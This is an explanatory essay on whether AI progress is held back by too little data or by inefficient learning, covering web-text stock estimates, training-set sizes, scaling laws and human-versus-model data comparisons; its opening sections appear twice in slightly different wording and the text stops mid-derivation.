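# Is AI short of data, or does it use data inefficiently?

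## What does it mean to say that AI is short of data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn almost all their abilities from data. Developers train them on trillions of words of text and then on narrower material that teaches particular skills. For years the models improved as the amount of data grew, but the supply now grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, while the computing power used in the first stage of training quadruples.

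An AI system is short of data when it needs more for some task than anyone can supply. The problem may be the supply, if the world contains too little usable data, or the need, if the world contains enough but models use it badly. Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts both explanations in *More learning, less data*. He writes that new sources are running out, and that a person becomes a reasonably intelligent being on orders of magnitude less data.

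### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that repeating this prediction produces a whole answer one token at a time. The model's predictions depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

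In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a broad body of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Researchers call the size of the error the loss. The model learns whatever lowers the loss, including grammar and chemistry, without separate lessons in either, and after trillions of tokens it becomes broadly competent.

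Post-training then adapts this competence to particular uses. Some of it works just like pretraining on better material, with the model learning to predict good answers written by experts. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times. These complete attempts, called rollouts, are scored by a program or against a set of written criteria. For a coding task, the program might run the code to test whether it works. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful rollouts more likely.

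Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as a way of manufacturing data, since it uses computing power to find good attempts for the model to train on. He says each task takes hundreds to thousands of rollouts. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a task once in a thousand tries, about nine in ten batches of a hundred rollouts will contain no success to reinforce. This is one reason developers still buy demonstrations from human experts.

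People also speak of learning when the weights do not change at all. Give a model the manual for an unfamiliar piece of software and it can often use the software correctly for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, and it ends with the session unless someone supplies the manual again. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, isolated it in an unusually pure form. They trained a small model on 150 billion tokens of output from randomly generated programs, without a word of any human language, then froze its weights and fed it Wikipedia. A predictor with no knowledge at all needs eight bits to encode each byte of text. After a million bytes of context the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on which of six languages it was reading. It had acquired all of its English from the page in front of it. (The test is of prediction, and a model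 can do well at that without being able to hold a conversation.)

So models may be slow at one kind of learning but not another. Changing the weights usually takes a lot of data and has lasting effects, while adapting to the current input can take a single example but has no lasting effect.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

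A shortage of quantity means that developers don't have enough of the kinds of data they already use, such as encyclopaedia articles or programming exercises of the same difficulty. Forecasts that developers will run out of data from the internet concern this kind of shortage.

When data lacks quality, it contains examples of a skill but demonstrates the skill poorly. A collection of text might include many solved mathematics problems, most of them routine or carelessly written up. Step-by-step solutions to hard problems, checked by experts, would teach the same skill at a higher level. Filtering out bad examples also raises the average quality, even though it leaves less data.

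Coverage is whether the data shows a skill at all. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Plenty of finished spreadsheets may be available, but they don't record what the analyst did first, what she tried and discarded, or how she found an error. More or better finished spreadsheets wouldn't supply that record.

Tom Reed emphasizes this last shortage in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). For most jobs, he argues, the written record consists of description, commentary and advice, not the work itself. Programming is the main exception, because the code that programmers publish is the work. No comparable archive exists for closing a round of start-up funding. Reed compares training on text about work to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

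The distinction matters because a better learner helps with each shortage to a different degree. If the supply of text is tight, a learner that needs a tenth as much data will have plenty. If the relevant data doesn't exist, that learner still won't have enough, which is why Reed thinks efficiency cannot solve the problem. But coverage is seldom all or nothing. A trained accountant can look at a finished spreadsheet and work out roughly how somebody built it, so what counts as missing depends partly on what the learner can infer.

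## What does it mean to say that AI is short of data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn almost everything they can do from data. Developers train them on trillions of words of text and then on narrower material that teaches particular skills. For years the models improved as the amount of data grew, but that growth is now slow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent each year, while the computing power used in the first stage of training quadruples.

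A system is short of data when it needs more for some task than anyone can supply. Data might hold AI back because the supply is too small, with too little usable data in the world, or because the need is too large, with models making poor use of data that would otherwise be enough. Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts both explanations in *More learning, less data*. He writes that new sources are running out and that a person becomes reasonably intelligent on orders of magnitude less data.

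### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that repeating this prediction produces a whole answer, one token at a time. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its predictions depend on.

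In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a broad body of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Researchers call the size of the error the loss. The model learns whatever lowers the loss, including grammar and chemistry, without separate lessons in each subject, and after trillions of tokens it is broadly competent.

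Post-training then adapts this competence to particular uses. In some of it, experts write good answers and the model learns to predict them, just as in pretraining but with better material. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, is scored by a program or against written criteria. For a coding task, the program might run the code and check whether it works. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful rollouts more likely.

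Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as a way of manufacturing data, because developers use computing power to find good attempts for the model to train on. He puts the number of rollouts at hundreds to thousands per task. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a task once in a thousand tries, about nine in ten batches of a hundred rollouts will contain no success to reinforce. This is one reason developers still buy demonstrations from human experts.

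People also speak of learning when the weights do not change at all. Give a model the manual for an unfamiliar piece of software and it can often use the software correctly for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, and its effect ends with the session unless someone supplies the manual again. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, isolated it in an unusually pure form. They trained a small model on 150 billion tokens of output from randomly generated programs, without a word of any human language, then froze its weights and fed it Wikipedia. A predictor with no knowledge at all needs eight bits to encode each byte of text. After a million bytes of context the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on which of six languages it was reading. Whatever it had picked up about English came from the text in its input. (The test is of prediction,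 and a model can do well at that without being able to hold a conversation.)

A model can learn by changing its weights, which usually takes a great deal of data and has lasting effects, or by adapting to the current input, which can take a single example but has no lasting effect. A claim that models learn slowly may therefore be true of the first kind of learning and false of the second.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

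"Short of data" can also mean several things. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that a developer wants more of the kinds of data it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty. Forecasts that developers will run out of internet data are about this kind of shortage.

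Data is short on quality when it contains a skill but demonstrates it poorly. A collection of text might include many solved mathematics problems, most of them routine or carelessly written up. Step-by-step solutions to hard problems, written by people who are good at them, would teach the same skill at a higher level. Filtering out bad examples also raises the average quality, even though it leaves less data.

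Coverage is whether a skill appears in the data at all. Forethought's example is building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Plenty of finished spreadsheets may be available, but they do not record the steps an analyst took to build them. More or better finished spreadsheets would not supply that record.

Tom Reed emphasizes this last shortage in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that for most jobs, the written record consists of description, commentary and advice, with no record of the work itself. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers publish is the work. No comparable archive exists for closing a round of start-up funding. Reed compares training on text about work to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games.

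A more efficient learner does not help equally with all of these shortages. If it needs a tenth as much data, a tight supply of text becomes ample. But if no relevant data exists, even a tenth of the original requirement exceeds the supply, which is why Reed thinks efficiency cannot solve the problem. Coverage is rarely all or nothing, though. A trained accountant can look at a finished spreadsheet and work out roughly how somebody built it, so what counts as missing depends partly on how much the learner can infer from the data it has.

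### Data efficiency as a ratio

Data efficiency is a matter of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Many researchers call it sample efficiency. To compare two learners, take the data that learner A needs to reach performance p and divide it by the data that learner B needs to reach the same p:

ratio = A(p) / B(p)

If learner A needs a million examples to learn a task and learner B needs a thousand, B is a thousand times as data-efficient. This ratio depends on the learners, the task, the standard of performance and what each learner knew beforehand, and it can change greatly when any of these changes.

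A simple model from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, shows how the standard affects the ratio. The model represents a learner's performance after d examples as a curve f(d). A more efficient learner might get more from each example, as if each one counted a times, so its curve is f(a × d) and the ratio is a at every level of performance. Or it might start with earlier training worth c examples of the new task, so its curve is f(d + c). This learner needs d − c examples where the novice needs d, and the ratio is d / (d − c).

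The ratio between the number of examples a novice needs and the number an experienced learner needs depends on the standard they must reach, even when the learners stay the same. Suppose the experienced learner's earlier training is worth 1,000 examples. At a standard where the novice needs 1,100 examples, the experienced learner needs 100, and the ratio is 11. At a higher standard, where the novice needs 10,000, the experienced learner needs 9,000, and the ratio is about 1.1. At a standard where the novice needs 1,000 or fewer, the experienced learner needs none, and the ratio has no finite value.

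Data efficiency also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues looked for ways to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. On 200 million tokens of web text, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one. When they took a similar approach to further training on mathematical text, training on about 4 billion tokens gave better results than the default recipe did on 73 billion, and they report a ratio of 17.5. Neither figure measures the method's efficiency in general.

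Prior knowledge is harder to hold constant, because people have so much of it. Samuel Knoche, in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), draws on an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised a simple platform game, for instance by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the same changes did little harm to an artificial agent that they tested on a smaller, related game, because it had never relied on knowing things such as what a ladder is for. Any ratio between the people's performance and the agent's would have changed greatly, although neither had become better or worse at learning. Knoche concludes that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one specifies the priors. François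 Chollet had already taken priors into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill over some range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without controlling for priors and experience, he argued, a developer can use unlimited experience to produce a skilled system that hardly generalises at all.

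Any comparison of how efficiently AI and people learn also depends on what counts as data. Patel observes in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with a game neither had seen. But the program plays dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game, so it is the more efficient learner if only real steps count, but may not be if simulated steps count too. The wrong measure of performance can make the comparison impossible. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that people would be far worse than a language model at predicting the next token. No amount of reading would bring a person up to the model's level on that measure, so the ratio between the amounts of data each needs to reach it would be undefined.

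### The argument for inefficient use

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction of the case for inefficient use, based on claims that Patel and Forethought make in different places and for somewhat different purposes.

1. The general data that exists is enough to build a broad foundation, and a developer pays for that foundation once.
2. People who have a foundation learn new specialities from little data, so efficient learning is possible.
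3. A system that learned continually could add specialities one after another, without starting over and without forgetting the earlier ones.
4. Developers could obtain, at acceptable cost, the data that each speciality would then require.

Therefore the binding constraint, the one whose loosening would bring progress, is how models use data. If the argument is sound, improving how models learn would help more than collecting more text.

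The point about paying once comes from Patel, who notes that developers spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, and uses this to explain why they can afford to be so wasteful. In the reconstruction, the same point is a reason to set aside the vast amount of data that pretraining uses. If all later uses share that pretraining, the amount is no objection to the claim that each new speciality could need little data.

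Patel also writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs something like that. Both learners already have a foundation, so the comparison avoids the worst of the problem with priors. Forethought calls humans a proof of concept for efficient learning. They prove that a physical system can learn efficiently, but engineers could still take decades to build another that can.

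Besides learning efficiently within a session, a model needs continual learning, the ability to retain new knowledge without losing what it already knew. A model that learns a company's procedures and forgets them overnight needs the same data again, and one that retains them by overwriting what it knew about accounting has gained little. Patel regards data efficiency and continual learning as deeply connected. A single job yields relatively little data, so only an efficient learner could take anything lasting from it.

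The claim about cost depends on everything above it, particularly the word "then", because Forethought has in mind a much better learner than today's. Patel reckons that teaching today's learner each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking criteria. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would yield roughly 300 years of experience per occupation (1,000 times a third of a year). Its greater worry is that organisations would refuse to share the data they have.

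Patel leans towards inefficiency as the explanation, and thinks developers have so far made up for it mainly by adding more and better data. Forethought also leans towards inefficiency, because it expects AI systems to do the research that produces an efficient learner. It thinks data shortages would slow this research but not stop it. The forecasters at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lean towards scarcity, by which they mean that the stock of data is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expected models to use up the supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Reed also leans towards scarcity, but he means that some data is missing altogether, and a larger internet of the same kind would not supply it.

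Nathan Lambert disputes whether developers should close the gap first, an objection that could hold even if all four premises are true. In a reply to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he accepts that the brain shows efficient learning is possible, but adds that reproducing it might take $100 trillion of research. He would rather see developers build on what current models already do well, which he expects to be transformative anyway.

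## Is there enough general data to build a foundation?

Developers have already built broadly competent models from existing data, so in one sense the first premise is true. But the models alone do not show how much of the available data was needed to build them. The usual reference on this is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), still cites the 2026 to 2032 forecast based on that estimate.

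### Counting the text on the web

Nobody keeps a count of all the text on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues built one up from parts. They put the number of pages in Google's index at about 250 billion and the plain text on an average page at about 7,000 bytes. A token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

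All these inputs are uncertain, especially the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that allowed for this uncertainty gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

As a check, they also used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up such contributions over the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. This total includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so it is only an upper limit.

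Much of this text does little to improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated text is good enough to train on, based on other researchers' experiments comparing models trained on differently filtered web text. They then raised their estimate of the usable data because a model can learn from the same text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having roughly three to five times as much data.

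Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion, close to the level on the paper's chart. In the summary on Epoch's website, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock at around 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Both figures consist largely of repeated text, and the amount of distinct, usable text is around 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

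The same group estimated in 2022 that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and expected developers to use them up by 2024. The estimate rose thirtyfold in two years because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could beat collections of books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. So a good part of the scarcity in the first estimate came from not knowing how to use existing text, which gives some support to the view that AI uses data inefficiently.

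To estimate when training sets would be as large as the stock, Villalobos and colleagues also projected how fast the sets would grow. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the largest in 2028 would hold 10 × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion tokens.

A second projection works from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that a given computing budget goes furthest when the model sees about 20 tokens for each weight. If C is the number of operations and D the number of tokens, the model has D / 20 weights, so C = 6 × (D / 20) × D and

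D = √(20C / 6)

A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore requires ten times as much text. Combining the two projections gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock. Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The forecast put an 80 per cent probability on this happening between 2026 and 2032.

### Is the forecast on course?

If the largest training sets grew at the historical rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 60 trillion in 2026. The sets developers have disclosed are smaller. In the table, the figures up to February 2026 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a website that quotes developers' own reports. The last two come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the page accompanying Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*.

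| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | about 30.5 trillion, partly images |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
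| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 2026 | about 48 trillion, including images, video and audio |

Training sets grew roughly 1.5 times a year between Llama 3.1, with 15.6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 33 trillion about two years later. At that pace, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031, late in Epoch's range. If growth returned to 2.4 times a year, it would reach that size around the end of 2028. With different endpoints, there is hardly any growth, because Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion from early 2025 is larger than every later figure in the table except Xiaomi's.

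I wouldn't lean hard on any of these rates.

Token counts are not strictly comparable, since developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens for its model and estimates that other common methods would count the same text as more than 15 trillion. The amount of training data also depends on what a developer wants from a model. Xiaomi trained the larger version of MiMo-V2.5 on only 27 trillion tokens, according to its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* page.

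The leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing the size of their training sets, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Stanford HAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that withhold it, and any of them could be using much more data than the table shows. *MAI-1*, a page on a personal website, puts the training set of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 at 30 trillion tokens.

Developers who disclose the size of a training set usually don't disclose its contents. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases whose weights anyone can download. Thirty-seven met the paper's standard for disclosing the amount of data, but only three met its standard for disclosing the breakdown by subject area. Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell how much of a training set is repeated text or how much of it people wrote. Meta reported using no text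 from other language models in pretraining Llama 3.1, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus and reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning tokens that models or programs produced. A training set like that draws on much less human text than its size suggests.

Based on public figures, data use is behind the forecast's median, but the forecast has not been proved wrong. Epoch's most aggressive scenario looks less accurate. It assumed that developers would train models on far more text than the 20-token rule recommends and, in the extreme case, would use the whole stock by 2025. No disclosed training set comes close to using the whole stock.

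Slow growth in training sets is also ambiguous evidence of scarcity. Developers might have run out of text worth adding, and Stanford HAI notes that leading researchers have publicly claimed this. Or developers might have found that cleaning and selecting text worked better than collecting more of it, and Stanford HAI describes a wider shift in research toward that approach.

### What the count leaves out

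Epoch counted only public text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold a similar amount. They doubted that developers would be able to use much of it, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and the data is split among competing companies.

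Even if developers could use all of it, the paper calculates that doing so would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The delay is short because demand grows exponentially. When demand multiplies by 2.4 every year, tripling the supply delays the shortage by about 15 months. At 1.5 times a year, the delay is closer to three years.

The paper counts each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens of text. By that measure, the web's images come to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which is about 1.4 million years of footage. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that this would not be enough to prevent a shortage. But the 30 is an assumption, and the totals are proportional to it. It also doesn't measure whether a second of video teaches a model as much as 30 tokens of prose, which would depend heavily on what the model is meant to learn.

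Text written by models is growing fastest. In 2024 OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Some of this ends up on the web. Stanford HAI reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that models have generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. So a growing web does not necessarily mean a growing stock of human text, and developers who want only human writing have to separate it from model output. Whether synthetic text can replace human text is a question of training methods, but Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining.

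### What a foundation costs

The best-known cost figures are for computing power. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) repeats estimates from the Stanford AI Index of about $79 million for training GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These models are older, and the largest training runs now use more computing power.

Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, though they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers appear to be starting to pay for data. In May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for training, and by mid-2025 Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organisations. Stanford HAI lists these deals without prices and connects them to a decline in openly available training data.

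Text is cheap for developers mainly because people had already written it for other reasons. The paper estimates the cost of commissioning more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Llama 3.1's training set has about 12 trillion words. Writing it from scratch at the same rate of pay would cost tens of billions of dollars, well over a hundred times the estimated cost of computing power. If the owners of existing text could charge anything near what it would cost to replace, building the foundation would be far more expensive.

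As Patel points out, developers can spread the cost of training a foundation over billions of sessions. Each session has to cover its share of that cost, plus the cost of running the model. At the estimated $170 million for Llama 3.1, that share is 17 cents over a billion sessions and less than 2 cents over ten billion. If developers spent the same sum on a speciality with 10,000 users, each user would have to cover $17,000. So the wasteful learning that developers can afford in a foundation would cost too much in most specialities.

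Training uses up computing power, but the text can be reused for later models and by other developers. About 70 per cent of the corpus in *Motif 3* comes from Nemotron, a family of datasets that anyone can download. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

That example also shows that "once" is too strong. The additional training was about as large as the original, and DeepSeek more than doubled its training tokens between its third and fourth generations. Developers renew their foundations with each generation, and knowledge of the world goes out of date anyway. The premise still holds if it means that all users share the cost of each new foundation. It would be in doubt only if every new speciality needed its own foundation.

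Sharing the cost also increases the demand for data. When a model has many users, running it can cost more than training it, so a developer may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining. The smaller model is cheaper to run but performs slightly worse for the same training budget. Epoch's model of developers' profits suggested that it could make sense to exceed the 20-token rule by a factor of up to 100. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, on 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per weight, or 3,000 times what the rule recommends. The size of a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much data a foundation requires, because developers use some of that data to save on running costs.

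### Enough to start from, and enough to keep scaling

People often confuse the claim that existing data is enough to build a useful foundation with the claim that it is enough to keep improving models as before, by increasing their size and training data together.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its larger model, trained on 33 trillion tokens, trailed the best closed models on reasoning tests by about three to six months. That is the developer's own assessment, but the model would still be broadly capable even if it were much further behind. Its training set is about a ninth of Epoch's estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so by the rule of six operations per weight per token, pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations. The run that would exhaust Epoch's stock would take about 5,000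 times as many.

Smaller training sets can also produce capable models. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI pretrained its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on about 6 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI calls a later version's results comparable to those of xAI's far larger Grok 4 on several tests. That seems generous, because its chart for a 2025 high-school mathematics competition shows 78 per cent for Olmo 3 and about 93 per cent for Grok 4. Still, 78 per cent is a high score for a model that used a fiftieth of the estimated stock.

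The second claim is weaker, and a scaling law shows why. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has the form

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more data shrinks the third. If D stops growing, no increase in N can bring the loss below E + B / Dᵝ.

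Villalobos and colleagues used this law to estimate what would happen if training sets stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens. Developers could still improve models by making them larger, with total gains equivalent to using up to about a hundred times more computing power while growing models and datasets together. After that, gains from larger models would level off. They expected AI as a whole to keep progressing, because they thought investment would shift to synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, and that some of these efforts would succeed.

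A plateau of this kind would leave the foundation intact. A model at the plateau would be better than any model trained on less of the same data, and it would keep everything it had learned. So someone can believe that scaling on human text is about to plateau and still accept the first premise.

The two claims are linked again if today's models have too little general knowledge to learn a new speciality from little data. Perhaps that knowledge would have to be much deeper, and perhaps only further scaling would deepen it enough. In that case a shortage of general data would hold back the learning of specialities as well. The answer depends on how much a learner gets out of what it already knows, which can't be determined from the amount of text on the web. People are the obvious comparison, because they start from far less text than any of these models.

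## How much more data do models need than people?

The second premise is that people learn new specialities from little data, which proves that efficient learning is possible. Arguments about it usually start from whole lifetimes. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

A training set of 20 trillion tokens is about 100,000 times as large as a person's language input, and one of 200 trillion is about a million times as large. Patel's estimate of a close to million-fold gap uses the top of his range for frontier models, but no developer has disclosed a training set anywhere near 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set has 33 trillion tokens, which is about 120,000 times as large if the person's words are counted as 280 million tokens.

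Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour may be too high. It gives nearly 12 million words a year, whereas Knoche cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. If children hear fewer words, the gap between models and people is larger. Knoche uses 100 million words by the age of 12 and describes the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, but by his own figures it is more than five.

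The ratio also doesn't account for how different a frontier model's abilities are from an 18-year-old's. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, points out that even a weak language model has far broader knowledge than any one person. A fair ratio would use the amount of text a model needs to match an 18-year-old at the things an 18-year-old can do. That amount can't be inferred from the size of a training set, because developers often overtrain their models. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much more data a model takes in, but a poor measure of how well either learner uses it.

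### Evolution and the senses

Even if evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, babies couldn't inherit anything like a trained model, because it wouldn't fit in the genome. Patel makes this argument, putting the genome at 3 gigabytes and the weights of a frontier model at terabytes. His figure for the genome is generous, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each take up about 0.75 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up about 2,000 times that.

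But a baby could inherit a better way of learning, and the instructions for that might be short. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a model on the output of random programs, which can be generated with little code. The model had not been trained on any human language before, yet it adapted to six of them. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and a good loss function.

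Knoche doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections, because the biologically plausible rules that researchers have proposed do not work as well as the standard method on large networks. He finds inborn rewards such as curiosity more promising. A reward for novelty helped the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where points are so rare that a program exploring at random almost never scores.

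If evolution gave people a better learning process, then they do learn more from each example than models do. Comparing the two would be unfair only to the extent that people inherit knowledge, and the genome limits how much they can inherit.

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. In 2024 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. Knoche corrects this estimate in an appendix. LeCun had assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second, but measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits, an eighth as much. Because the two eyes see mostly the same things, Knoche counts them as 1.2 eyes. By the age of 12, that gives

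1 million fibres × 1.2 × 10 bits per second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

He compares this with 40 trillion tokens of text at about 4 bits of information each, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

Knoche measures text and vision differently, which makes his figures for them hard to compare. He counts only the information that would remain in text after very good compression, but he counts everything that leaves the retina, much of which he acknowledges is still redundant. By his figures, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 43 billion bits.

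Villalobos and colleagues, by contrast, use a rate of 30 tokens per second of video. At that rate, 12 years of sight come to 6 billion tokens, and the model has received nearly 7,000 times as much data as the child. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is also far less than the model has received. These estimates vary so widely that sensory data could explain all of the gap or hardly any of it.

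Blind people and deaf people provide more direct evidence. Patel argues that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the sensory data they lack can't be what makes people smart. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes the same argument in his comments on Knoche's essay and extends it to people who are both deaf and blind. He recalls that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of sensory data, though he says he didn't check the figure.

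If Byrnes is right about that, a child blind from birth receives less than a sixth of the information in Knoche's text corpus. But Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the total, which would mean they carry about as much information as vision. In that case, the blind child would still receive about 15 times as much information as the model. Blind people show that people can do without sight, but even a deafblind child learns a great deal from touch and movement.

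Another possibility is that children get better data, because adults teach them in a sensible order or because they choose what to explore. Knoche doubts that teaching explains much. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child meets, ordering the material from easy to hard brought little improvement. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that children will choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, which is an inefficient way to gather information.

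### Would a bigger model need less data?

The brain is also larger than any current model. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. Bigger models learn more from each token, so size might explain why people need less data, but Patel says that even infinitely many weights would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold.

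His estimate comes from the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

As before, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The parameter term, P, is A / Nᵅ and the data term, Q, is B / Dᵝ, and neither term depends on the other.

Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of computing power between N and D in the best way. Training takes computing power in proportion to N × D, so the developer could make N 1 per cent larger and D 1 per cent smaller at the same cost. P would then fall by about α per cent and Q would rise by about β per cent. At the best division, this swap brings no gain in either direction, so the fall in P must equal the rise in Q:

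αP = βQ, which means P = (β/α)Q

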